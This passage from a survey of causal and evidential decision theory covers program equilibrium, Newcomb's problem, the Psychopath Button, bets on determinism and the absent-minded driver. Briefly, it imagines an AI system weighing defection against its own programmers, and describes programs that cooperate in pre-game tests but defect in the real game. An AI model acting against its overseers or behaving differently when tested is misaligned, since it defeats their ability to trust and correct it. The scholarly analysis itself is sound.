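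*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), which LaVictoire co-wrote, gives a sounder treatment. It studies a program called *FairBot*, which cooperates if Peano Arithmetic proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. As long as Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property *unexploitable*.

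Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does, so it may seem that they could just as easily both defect, but Löb's theorem rules this out. Let S be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If S is provable, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so S is true. Peano Arithmetic can prove this implication from FairBot's code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove S. Both programs therefore find a proof and cooperate.

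The same pattern of reasoning led Slepnev's agent to take 5 over 10, and it can also work against cooperation. *CupodBot*, a program from later work, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though this rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. If "CupodBot defects against CupodBot" is provable, CupodBot finds the proof and defects, so by Löb's theorem the statement is provable.

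FairBot can cooperate with programs whose code differs from its own, including versions of itself in other programming languages and even some that use different axioms. But it also cooperates with *CooperateBot*, the program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could safely have got 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a real fault, because many things in the world resemble CooperateBot. Someone with a cold could say that the virus is "cooperating" by not mutating into something worse, but nobody would infect their friends to repay it.

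*PrudentBot* corrects the fault by adding a second condition. It cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against *DefectBot*, the program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second condition. FairBot meets it, because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But Peano Arithmetic can't prove that no such proof exists, because that would also prove its own consistency, which it can't do. PrudentBot therefore checks the second condition in Peano Arithmetic plus an axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent.

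Each program earns the following against four opponents:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Its own copy | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal algorithm | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The causal algorithm matches PrudentBot in the first two columns, where the opponent passes the swap test, and falls behind in the other two.

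FairBot and PrudentBot are examples of *modal agents*, whose actions depend only on what they can prove about how their opponent acts towards them and towards certain simpler programs. CliqueBot isn't one, because it can treat two programs differently when they behave identically but have different text. Some modal agents can be exploited, such as CooperateBot, which always cooperates.

PrudentBot isn't the best possible entry either, because no program is. For any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Barasz and colleagues show that the problem remains even if every entrant is a modal agent. One of their examples, *TrollBot*, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. They think such opponents are unlikely to arise naturally, but they couldn't find a precise definition of "optimal" that excludes them.

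### What program equilibrium says about the causal rule

The original FairBot searches an infinite set of proofs. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) work with *DupocBot*, a version that considers only proofs up to a fixed length, and check their results with the proof assistant Lean. They also settle the open question of what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. The two programs are identical except that "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped. Swapping the two words in a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the programs' searches succeed or fail together and their outputs must be opposite. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

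Because of the limit on proof length, the outcomes of some other pairings are unknown. An opponent may cooperate only because its own search for a proof failed. To cooperate in return, DupocBot would need a proof, within its own length limit, that a search of that size fails, and nobody knows whether proofs that short exist.

Duclaux and colleagues then let two authors each choose from eight programs, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 in place of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The equilibria fall into three groups. In one, the programs always cooperate and each author gets 2. In another, both programs cooperate with probability 11/18 and each author gets 1.5 on average. In the third, the programs always defect and each author gets 0. So reading code makes cooperation possible, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both authors choose DupocBot with probability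 at least 1/9.

To see which equilibrium a population of programs would reach, they simulated a population in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. Every starting population they sampled ended in full cooperation, and 97.5% did when the library included two more programs. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, which formalizes nine programs in Lean, also reports a broad range of cooperative equilibria. An AI system re-proved 40 of the paper's 45 theorems about how pairs of programs play.

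Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write the programs. In each of ten stages, two models wrote programs that played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each model could see the code its opponent had submitted in the stage before. The programs used their opponents' code most in the first stage and later relied more on the history of play, like tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Much of the cooperation in this experiment may therefore be due to repetition, which also allows agents who follow the causal rule to cooperate.

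These results show that an author who submits the causal algorithm can do worse than one who submits PrudentBot. A defender of the causal rule can accept this, as with Sjölander's policy-maker, because the author's choice of program causally affects what her opponent does. Conitzer and Oesterheld acknowledge that program equilibrium does not address how the program itself should reason. Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether their theorems imply that sufficiently rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, mainly because the theorems assume a perfectly reliable exchange of source code.

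Duclaux and colleagues drop that assumption and allow a program to receive only partial information about its opponent's code. An author has *undetectable deviations* if she can always replace her program with one that looks the same to her opponent but plays whatever action she likes. If both authors have them, the pure-strategy equilibria between programs lead to exactly the same outcomes as the pure-strategy Nash equilibria of the original game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both programs defect.

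For example, suppose the opponent can only test her program on a fixed list of inputs before the game. If the real game isn't on the list, she can submit a program that cooperates in every test and defects in the game. The opponent gets the same test results from this program as from one that always cooperates, so its output is the same for both. She can therefore hold that output fixed when she compares the two programs, as the causal rule requires.

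## Apparent failures with no other agent present

A commenter on LaVictoire's primer claimed that the difference between the two theories has nothing to do with other agents. If that is right, replacing a person with a mindless mechanism should not change either theory's advice, and in Newcomb's problem it doesn't. Suppose a scanner measures the agent's brain on Monday, and a circuit drops $1,000,000 into the closed box if the reading resembles those of people who take one box. If the scanner is as reliable as the predictor, P(K | a) and the payoffs are unchanged, so each theory gives the same advice as before.

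The scanner still responds to how the agent thinks, so for this purpose it is a predictor. A better test would have no predictor or copy of the agent. LaVictoire seems to have assumed that the causal rule would pass such a test. In *Decision Theories*, he asks that a replacement answer at least as well as the causal rule and, in particular, always be right in one-player games. But five years earlier, the philosopher Andy Egan had proposed a one-player game that the causal rule seems to get wrong.

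### The Psychopath Button

In Egan's *Psychopath Button* (2007), an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like to live in a world without them, but she would much rather stay alive. She is fairly sure that she isn't a psychopath. She is also nearly sure that only a psychopath would press the button, although pressing it wouldn't turn her into one. Suppose her utilities are these:

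| | She is a psychopath | She isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −80 | 20 |
| Don't press | 0 | 0 |

Suppose also that 92% of the people who would press are psychopaths, compared with 2% of those who wouldn't, and that she initially thinks she is 10% likely to press. The probability that she is a psychopath is then 0.1 × 0.92 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.11. Under the causal rule, pressing is worth 0.11 × (−80) + 0.89 × 20 = 9 and not pressing is worth 0, so she should press. But people who press get 0.92 × (−80) + 0.08 × 20 = −72 on average.

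In the smoking lesion case, smoking is better by the same amount whether or not the agent has the lesion. In the psychopath button case, pressing the button is better only if the agent isn't a psychopath, and her decision to press is strong evidence that she is one.

Schwarz denies that the causal rule requires her to press. The figure of 9 is based on her beliefs before she noticed which option she was inclined to choose. If x is the probability that she will press, the probability that she is a psychopath is 0.02 + 0.9x, and pressing is worth 18 − 90x. At x = 0.5, pressing is worth −27, so she becomes less inclined to press. Once x falls below 0.2, pressing is worth more than 0, and she becomes more inclined to press again. Her beliefs settle at x = 0.2, where the probability that she is a psychopath is also 0.2 and both options are worth 0. Schwarz concludes that she should end up undecided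 about pressing and unsure whether she is a psychopath. Joyce's solution to Death in Damascus uses the same kind of adjustment.

On this reply, the causal rule no longer recommends pressing, but the options tie, so it permits both. If she presses, she joins a group that averages −72. *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) mentions a view of Frank Arntzenius's that avoids this difficulty, on which decision theory recommends states of belief rather than acts. An agent who has reached the tie has then met all the theory's requirements, but she still has to choose whether to press the button.

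Other defenders compare the case with Newcomb's problem. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute causal decision theory, Egan's case doesn't either. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* also defends the theory by pointing out that its supporters already accept, in Newcomb's problem, that the rational act can be very bad news. The parallel is imperfect, however, because taking both boxes makes someone $1,000 richer than she would otherwise have been, whatever the closed box contains, while whether pressing the button makes someone better off depends on what kind of person she is.

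Solomon suggests in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* that risk aversion may explain part of the intuition against pressing. Pressing is a gamble with her life, while not pressing has a certain outcome, and people often prefer certainty to a gamble with a higher expected value.

Egan's cases also led to new theories, including Dorothy Edgington's proposal that an agent should assume she does the act and then weight each outcome by the probability that the act brings it about. An agent who assumes that she presses the button thinks that she is probably a psychopath and that pressing will kill her, so she doesn't press it. But in *Conditional causal decision theory reduces to evidential decision theory*, Mohajeri (2023) shows that this proposal gives up causal decision theory's answer about smoking.

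In Mohajeri's version, a long life is worth 10, a short life is worth 0 and smoking adds 1. Because of a gene, smokers have a 60% chance of cancer and quitters have a 20% chance. Smoking causes the joy of smoking, so it causes the outcome "a short life with the joy of smoking", even though it doesn't cause cancer. That outcome is therefore weighted by smokers' full 0.6 probability of cancer. Smoking is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 11 = 5 and quitting is worth 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the agent should quit, as evidential decision theory also recommends. Mohajeri argues that causal and evidential decision theory agree in every decision problem.

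### Betting on the past and on the laws

One could doubt that pressing a button reveals so much about a person's character. Ahmed later devised bets in which the correlation is perfect and follows from physics. *Determinism* is the thesis that the laws of nature, together with the state of the universe at any one time, fix its state at every other time. Suppose an agent is certain that determinism is true. She must either raise her arm or keep it down, and either act counts as a bet on P, the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws determined that she would keep it down. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gives these payoffs:

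| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep down | $1 | −$10 |

Raising her arm pays $9 more in both columns. She can't affect yesterday or the laws, so under the causal rule she should raise it. But if she raises it, P was false and she loses $1, whereas if she keeps it down, P was true and she wins $1. The other two payoffs can't occur. Two of the four payoffs were also impossible in the game between identical programs, but this bet involves no second program. Kment agrees with Ahmed that she should keep her arm down, and compares raising it to betting that you are not taking that very bet.

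Ahmed's other bet is on the laws of nature. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren 2021) points out that under the standard causal rule, an agent should deny Newtonian physics, however confident she is that it is true. This is because the rule is usually combined with Lewis's account of what would have happened if she had acted differently. On that account, we keep the past almost exactly as it was and allow a small violation of the laws just before the act.

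Suppose she affirms Newtonian physics and is right. If she had denied it, with the same past, something would have had to violate Newton's laws, so her denial would also have been true. Since denying it would be true whenever affirming it would be, denial is never worse, even if she is 99% sure that the physics is correct.

We could instead keep the laws fixed and let the past differ slightly. This gives the right answers to both bets, but Kment constructs another bet that it gets wrong. Schwarz's *Decision-making under determinism* (2014) describes the underlying problem. We have no control over the past or the laws, so it seems we should hold both fixed when we compare options. But under determinism, the past and the laws together allow only one option.

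### Elga's two questions

In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) asks two questions. Must someone who cares only about speaking the truth, and who is confident that a deterministic theory is true, say "yes" when asked whether it is? And must she take both boxes when doing so causally dominates taking one? Causal decision theorists want to answer "yes" to both, but Elga proves that no theory in a very wide family implies both answers. In these theories, an option's value is its expected value on the supposition that the agent takes it. The family includes both causal and evidential decision theory, which differ only in the kind of supposition they use.

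Let D be the deterministic theory. In the first problem, the agent endorses D by raising her hand and denies it by keeping her hand down. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with D, entails that she raises her hand now. In the second problem, she gets $1,000,000 if H is true, whatever she does, and a further $1,000 if she keeps her hand down. Keeping it down dominates raising it, just as taking both boxes dominates taking one in Newcomb's problem.

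The conflict between the two answers can be derived as follows:

1. Suppose she raises her hand. If D is true, H is true too, because the state of the world in 1900 must have led to the raised hand. So H is at least as probable as D on this supposition.
2. Suppose she keeps it down. If H is true, D must be false, because H and D together entail a raised hand. So H is at most as probable as D's being false.
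3. If she should endorse D in the first problem, D must be more probable on the supposition that she raises her hand than its falsehood is on the supposition that she keeps it down.
4. It follows that H is more probable on the supposition that she raises her hand than on the supposition that she keeps it down.
5. A large enough prize for H then outweighs the bonus for keeping her hand down, so in some versions of the second problem she should raise it.

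Say she gives D a probability of 70% on either supposition. H then has a probability of at least 70% if she raises her hand and at most 30% if she doesn't. The difference is worth at least 0.4 × $1,000,000 = $400,000, far more than the $1,000 bonus. Because H concerns the year 1900, a causal theorist would want it to have the same probability either way, but no probability is both at least 70% and at most 30%.

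Elga describes several possible responses without choosing among them. If the laws only summarize what happens, one might argue that the agent's act helps determine the laws, so she needn't endorse D. One might also reject dominance reasoning in such a strange case, or look for a theory outside the family. Ralph Wedgwood's *benchmark theory*, which is outside it, gives both attractive answers, but critics have proposed counterexamples.

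James Joyce suggests that an agent isn't really facing a choice if the laws and the past settle what she will do. On this view, she should compare her options only on the assumption that the deterministic theory is false. Kment replies with another bet. Betting on determinism pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 if it is false. An agent who ignored the possibility of determinism would bet against it to win the dollar, even if she were almost certain it was true.

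### Three attempts to keep both answers

Sandgren and Williamson keep the causal rule but tell the agent to ignore any outcome that she is certain would violate the laws. She adjusts her probabilities to fit the remaining outcomes and then applies the causal formula. In their example, Simone gives a probability of 0.99 to H, a proposition about the past. She can accept a bet that wins her a $10,000 car if H is true and loses her $10 if it is false. But she knows that H and the laws together determine that she won't bet. Under the ordinary causal rule, betting is worth 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90. Once she ignores the impossible win, it is worth −$10, so she refuses.

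In an ordinary Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't know that any particular outcome would violate the laws of nature, so she ignores none of them and takes both boxes. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes in every version of the problem.

Kment's objection uses a coin that landed yesterday, with a 40% chance of heads. Raising her arm now wins the agent $1 if either P is true or the coin landed heads. Keeping it down wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. The laws of nature allow her to win or lose with either act, so Sandgren and Williamson's theory doesn't remove any outcomes. It therefore ranks raising her arm higher, as the ordinary causal rule does. But if she raises it, P is false, so she wins only on heads and has a 40% chance of winning. If she keeps it down, P is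 true, so she wins on tails and has a 60% chance.

In Kment's theory, the agent evaluates each option by assuming it is compatible with all the facts her decision can't affect. In Ahmed's bet on the past, raising her arm is compatible with those facts only if P is false, so it is worth −$1. Keeping her arm down is compatible with them only if P is true, so it is worth $1.

In Newcomb's problem, the theory's answer depends on what the agent believes about determinism. Suppose she thinks the closed box is equally likely to be full or empty and that the predictor is 99% accurate. If she is certain that facts beyond her influence determine her choice, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, as under the evidential rule. If she is certain that they don't, the values are $500,000 and $501,000, as under the causal rule. If she is unsure, each option's value is a weighted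 average of its causal and evidential values.

Kment accepts the odd consequence that an agent should take both boxes if she believes that the past gave one of her options a 99.99% chance, but only one box if she believes that the past settled her choice completely. Kment answers that her other probabilities jump at the same point. If both options are possible, assuming that one of them is possible gives her no information about what is in the box, but if the past permits only one, assuming that an option is possible amounts to assuming that she takes it.

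Fusco defends a causal theory without changing the formula, by treating the laws as a very accurate predictor. In one example, a predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected the agent to stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected the agent to go there. The agent trusts the predictor completely and starts out 75% confident that she will stay, so staying is worth 0.75 × $10 = $7.50 and going is worth 0.25 × $15 = $3.75. She leans towards staying, which makes her more confident that the money is in Hoboken, and she ends up sure that staying was right.

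In a second example, $5 is waiting for the agent in Secaucus, and a predictor has put $20 in the agent's bank account if she expected the agent to stay. Going is worth $5 more whatever the predictor did, so the agent goes, and on the way the agent becomes sure that the predictor foresaw it. The agent starts both problems with the same beliefs but ends them with opposite ones. In Fusco's view, Elga has shown that no single set of final probabilities supports both attractive answers, but an agent can still reach both from the same starting beliefs.

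If the agent faced both problems at once, she would receive the sum of their payoffs. Staying would earn $30 if the predictors expected it and nothing if they didn't, while going would earn $20 or $25. Neither option dominates, so the causal theorist is not committed to either. Fusco's argument is limited in that it shows that an agent *may* come to endorse the deterministic theory, whereas Elga's first question was whether she must.

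### The absent-minded driver

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the *absent-minded driver* in 1997. A man is driving home at night on a road with two exits that look the same. The first leads to a dangerous district, which is worth $0 to him, and the second leads home, which is worth $4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, which is worth $1. When he reaches an exit, he can't tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one.

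Before he sets off, he can plan to continue with probability p at each exit. He then gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p² dollars. This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is about $1.33. Without a coin or other random device, he can only plan to exit every time, which gets him $0, or to continue every time, which gets him $1, so he plans to continue.

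Suppose he has no random device and now sees an exit. He expected to continue at both exits, so he assigns a probability of one half to being at each. Under the causal rule, he assumes that he continues at the other exit whatever he does at this one. Continuing is worth $1, and exiting is worth 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $4 = $2, so he should exit. But he has the same information at both exits and reasons the same way at each, so if he accepts this argument, he turns off at the first exit and gets $0. The calculation includes a trip in which he continues at the first exit and turns off at the second, although nothing could lead him to treat them differently.

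The driver's choice at the other exit plays the same role as a copy's choice in the game between identical programs. A commenter on *Decision Theories* gives a real example of such repetition, saying that people with memory problems tend to repeat "spontaneous" interactions in essentially the same way. Under the evidential rule, the driver continues, because exiting now is evidence that he is at the first exit and will get $0, while continuing is evidence that he will reach the motel.

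The driver could also keep deliberating, like the agent with the button. If he notices that he is about to exit, he should conclude that this is the first exit and that he would take the next one. Continuing is then worth $4, so he changes his mind, and the argument for exiting applies again.

A random device solves his problem. If he continues two times out of three, he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so the exit in front of him is the first with probability 0.6. With his behavior at the other exit held fixed, the causal values are:

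- Exit: 0.6 × $0 + 0.4 × $4 = $1.60
- Continue: 0.6 × (2/3 × $1 + 1/3 × $4) + 0.4 × $1 = $1.60

The options tie, so under the causal rule he may keep to the best plan. If he expected to continue more often than that, exiting would look better, and if he expected to continue less often, continuing would look better. (Both values exceed the plan's $1.33 because trips that reach both exits count twice in them.)

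Taking the dependence into account in the wrong way can even hurt him. Suppose he treats his present choice of p as setting his behavior at both exits, but still gives the first exit a probability of 0.6. He then maximizes 0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p), which gives p = 1/3 and earns him only $1 a trip. He has counted the longer trips twice, once through the probabilities of the exits and once by letting a single choice govern both exits.

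### What an accident would change

In each of these cases, something that helps determine the act also affects the payoff other than through the act. It is the agent's character in the button case, the past and the laws of nature in Ahmed's bets, and the way the driver makes decisions in the driver's case. So the commenter was right that the number of agents is not what matters.

We can see the role of the driver's reasoning by imagining that he leaves the road by accident. If a gust of wind pushes his car off at one exit, this has no bearing on what he does at the other, so the causal figures are right. They are wrong for his decision, because a driver who reasoned differently would behave differently at both exits. His reasoning therefore connects the act to the rest of the payoff.

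Someone who presses the button by accident likewise learns nothing about whether she is a psychopath. Pressing is evidence of psychopathy only when she decides to press, so the correlation depends on her reasoning. But its source precedes that reasoning, since a psychopath who adopted a better decision theory might leave the button alone and would still be a psychopath. The case resembles the smoking lesion in this respect, except that the danger depends on what she does.

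In Ahmed's bet on the past, it makes no difference whether the agent's arm goes up by choice or by accident. If a cramp lifts it, P is still false, because the past and the laws determined the cramp too. Someone could even place the same kind of bet on whether a leaf will fall. The agent's reasoning has no special role in these cases, so copies and predictors can't explain the causal rule's troubles here as they do in the driver's case.

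## How accurate prediction must be, and how common it is

Most of the predictors and copies discussed so far have been perfect or nearly so, and people rarely meet either. But a prediction barely better than a coin toss can be enough to make people who follow the causal rule do worse on average than people who don't. Philosophers disagree about how many real choices involve predictions even that accurate.

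### Where the averages cross

Let R be the probability that the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right, and assume that it is the same for people who take one box and people who take both. Their average winnings are:

- One box: R × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: (1 − R) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

One-boxers average more money than two-boxers if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. At 60% accuracy, one-boxers average $600,000 and two-boxers $401,000. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes at 60%, but Neal thinks many people would still take one.

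In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, let q be the probability that the other player's choice matches the agent's. The averages are then:

- Cooperate: 2q + 0(1 − q) = 2q
- Defect: 1q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q

Cooperating does better on average than defecting when the opponent's choice matches the agent's more than 75% of the time. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Against this opponent, cooperating averages 1.6 and defecting 1.4. They also imagine an AI system that plays against its own programmers, who can predict its choice with 90% accuracy. If the programmers cooperate exactly when they expect the system to, cooperating averages 1.8 and defecting 1.2. At 70% accuracy, cooperating would average 1.4 and defecting 1.6.

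The two thresholds differ because the stakes differ. Lewis gives the general formula for the threshold as (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, defecting gains the agent 1 whatever the other player does, and the other player's cooperation is worth 2 to her whether or not she defects. So r is 1/2 and the threshold is 75%. If the gain from defecting equals the value of the other player's cooperation, r is 1 and even a perfect forecast only produces a tie between cooperating and defecting.

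All these averages condition on the choice. Cooperators get 1.6 on average, but defenders of the causal rule deny that this figure should guide someone who is still choosing. On their view, the opponent is equally likely to cooperate whichever option the person chooses, so defecting is better by 1 at both 80% and 50%. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, adds that higher average returns in Newcomb's problem don't show much, since for almost any two theories there are cases where one does better on average than the other.

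### What a track record measures

A predictor's overall success rate can be misleading. If 90% of people take both boxes, someone who always predicts "both" is right 90% of the time without knowing anything about any of them. Her accuracy is 100% for two-boxers and 0% for one-boxers, and the average of the two, 50%, is below the threshold. According to Neal, Stalnaker at first explained the predictor's record this way, because he assumed that almost everyone would take both boxes.

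Neal also considers a predictor who is right about 20% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers. The average accuracy, 55%, is above the threshold, and one-boxers win more on average, $200,000 against $101,000. But four in five one-boxers get nothing, and Neal wonders whether people who say they follow the evidential rule would take one box here.

A predictor can be usefully accurate about both one-boxers and two-boxers without exotic technology. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the rest to a category in which 55% do. The predictor forecasts "one box" for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 14% of the larger one. She is then right about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. To learn the rates in each category, she would have to convince many test subjects that they already faced a reliable predictor. That would be dishonest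 and expensive, but Neal thinks it could be done.

In 1992, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a program from MIT had predicted their choices in Newcomb's problem from their earlier answers. They said the program had been right about 92% of one-boxers and 83% of two-boxers, and 65% of the participants took one box. The program didn't exist, but Shafir and Tversky afterwards found a simple rule that would have been right about 70% of the time for each group. Neal thinks that figure is probably too high, because they chose the rule and tested it on the same 40 people.

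A larger experiment suggests that people don't calculate thresholds. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, put $1 in the open box and either $3 or nothing in the closed one, so r is 1/3 and the threshold is about 67%. In one of their studies, participants who believed an AI system had predicted their choice estimated its accuracy at about 62% on average. At that accuracy, one box is worth $1.86 and both are worth $2.14, so even the evidential rule recommends taking both. Yet 42% to 45% of the participants took one box, compared with about 15% when a random process filled the closed box. One-boxers and two-boxers also gave similar estimates of the system's accuracy.

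The AI system in these experiments made no real predictions. In a five-round version, it always predicted that some participants would take one box and that others would take both. Its success rate still rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the rounds, because people in the second group took both boxes more often. A predictor's record can therefore improve because people adapt to its predictions, even if it learns nothing about how they decide.

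### People who reveal how they will choose

A decision is *Newcomblike* when the choice is evidence about things that matter but that it doesn't cause. Soares argues in *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, another Minding Our Way post, that most human dealings are Newcomblike. People form impressions of one another within moments, partly from expressions and tones of voice that are hard to control. Before they hire someone, choose a roommate or make a deal, they try to get to know the other person, which means building a model of how that person decides. These impressions are often wrong, but the decision is still Newcomblike if they correlate with what the person will do.

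Soares's main example is a job interview. The interviewer forms an opinion from the candidate's confident or shy demeanor, and the candidate then acts boldly or timidly. The job is worth $100,000, and being laughed at costs $10.

| | Confident demeanor | Shy demeanor |
|---|---|---|
| Act boldly | $100,000 | −$10 |
| Act timidly | $100,000 | $0 |

A job candidate looks shy if she knows she will act timidly and confident if she knows she will act boldly. During the interview, she can't tell which impression she has made. Let c be the probability that she seemed confident. Under causal decision theory, acting timidly is worth c × $100,000 and acting boldly is worth $10 × (1 − c) less than that, so she should be timid unless she is certain that she seemed confident. But if she knows she reasons this way, she will have walked in looking shy and will get nothing, while a candidate who was going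 to be bold gets the job.

The interviewer only needs to judge slightly better than chance. Suppose demeanor matches behavior with probability q. Bold candidates then average q × $100,000 − (1 − q) × $10, and timid ones average (1 − q) × $100,000. Bold candidates do better when q is above about 50.0025%.

Like the hitchhiker, a candidate who follows the causal rule would commit to being bold before she arrived if she could, because the commitment would make her look confident. Soares finds the same idea in self-help books, which say that people can't reliably seem trustworthy unless they are.

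Soares's argument requires that a person who was going to act differently would have given off different signals, so correlation alone isn't enough. Suppose a bad night's sleep makes people both look shy and act timidly. Demeanor would still predict behavior, but a tired candidate who resolved to be bold would look just as shy. Her case would resemble the one about chewing gum and throat abscesses, in which even critics of the causal rule ignore the correlation.

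The timing of the signal also matters. A poker player may start to sweat because she has decided to bluff, and the causal rule already counts that sweat among the effects of bluffing. Only signals that come before the decision, or that come from how she decides rather than from the decision itself, cause difficulty. Soares mentions poker and Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as games in which players work to control signals that people usually can't control. In a two-player poker game against a sound opponent, a leak can only hurt the person who leaks, so she wants to hide it. A leak helps the job candidate, however, if she is going to be bold.

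Soares grants that many Newcomblike situations are harmless, because the other person's knowledge barely affects the payoffs. People also do well in many of the others, because they care about honor, fairness and being nice, and these concerns change the payoffs. A hitchhiker who would feel $2,000 worth of shame at cheating her driver has a reason to pay him $1,000 in the city, even under the causal rule. So the claim that Newcomblike situations are common doesn't imply that the causal rule leads people to bad choices equally often.

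### Signals the agent already knows about

If the candidate sees in a mirror just before the interview that she looks terrified, acting boldly is no longer evidence that she seemed confident. Her demeanor screens off her choice from the interviewer's opinion. Boldness would cost her $10 and timidity would cost her nothing, so she should be timid under both rules.

José Luis Bermúdez argues that the two rules generally agree in realistic cases. As Gallow explains in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, Bermúdez thinks that a real agent can get all the readily available information about a prediction before she chooses, so her choice tells her nothing new about it. Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, explains why this information must be hidden in a Newcomb problem. An agent who had it could always do the opposite of what the predictor expected, and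 then no predictor could reliably predict her choice.

Neal finds the problem in a story meant to mock two-boxers. An oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the closed box is empty. She gets $1,000 if she takes both boxes and nothing if she takes only the closed one.

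But people don't know everything about themselves. Neal's predictor could sort people by brain volume or by a gene variant, and a participant who didn't know her own category would have to treat her choice as evidence about it. The two rules would then disagree, which answers Bermúdez but gives little support to critics such as Yudkowsky and Soares. The participant's reasoning doesn't affect her brain volume, so these critics should take both boxes, as Neal also recommends.

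Seeing herself in the mirror doesn't get the terrified candidate the job, either. By then both rules recommend the same choice, but as in the hitchhiker's case, the agreement comes too late to help. She already looks terrified, partly because she expected to be timid.

### The dispute over realistic cases

Ahmed defends the evidential rule in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. He reviews supposed real cases from medicine, economics and psychology, along with versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and rejects most examples in which the rule is supposed to give bad advice, often by appeal to the tickle defence. According to Schwarz's *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, the only realistic cases Ahmed accepts are versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Ahmed thinks the tickle defence doesn't remove these because two people may deliberate in the same way, and neither can know the result until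 she has decided.

Schwarz thinks even Newcomb's original problem could be staged, because the agent only has to *believe* that someone has predicted her choice. In Schwarz's version, she takes a pill that stops her from forming memories for a few minutes. An experimenter then shows her $10 in an open box and tells her that she faced the same choice yesterday, after taking the same pill. The closed box holds $1,000 if she took only that box yesterday, and nothing otherwise. If she has seen the experimenter succeed with other people, who could be paid actors, Schwarz thinks she might well be more than 80% confident that the story is true, compared with a threshold of only 50.5% for these amounts.

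Lewis called Prisoner's Dilemmas "deplorably common" and the most down-to-earth versions of Newcomb's problem. Neal agrees that the causal and evidential rules may conflict in these cases but shows that the averages may not reverse. Suppose two embezzlers each decide whether to take $1,000 or let the other receive $1,000,000. One of them, Alice, knows only that they come from the same population, not what fraction of it cooperates. If she cooperates, she should raise her estimate of that fraction, and therefore of the probability that her partner cooperates. This increase is enough for the evidential rule to recommend cooperation unless she already has about as much evidence as she would get from watching 1,000 such people, half of whom cooperated.

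Yet if the embezzlers pair up at random, cooperators and defectors meet cooperative partners equally often, so cooperators end up $1,000 poorer than defectors on average. Their choices are evidence about the population only for someone who doesn't already know its makeup. Cooperators could end up richer on average only if people met partners who were more like them than a random member of the population is.

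Voting raises the same issue on a larger scale. Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems* calls it perhaps the most realistic example, because a large electorate probably includes people who think like the voter, so her decision to vote is evidence that they will vote too. Neal replies with the case of an unusually conscientious liberal voter in a country where most conscientious people are conservative. If she thinks her choice is a sign of what other conscientious people will do, but not of what anyone else will do, then her voting is evidence that her candidate will lose, and she should stay at home under the evidential rule.

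Gallow and Schwarz mention Calvinists, who believe that God settled long ago whether they are saved. If resisting temptation is a sign of salvation, each temptation resembles Newcomb's problem for someone who holds this belief, even if the belief is false. Bermúdez accepts that people face such choices but denies that the two rules disagree about them.

Briggs argues in *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?* that real cases in which the rules disagree are rare, and that changing other parts of the problem's description can often deal with them. The job interview is a possible example. If we describe the candidate as deciding that morning how to prepare, then preparing to be bold causes a confident demeanor, and both rules recommend it. But if she will reconsider that decision in the interview, the original problem returns.

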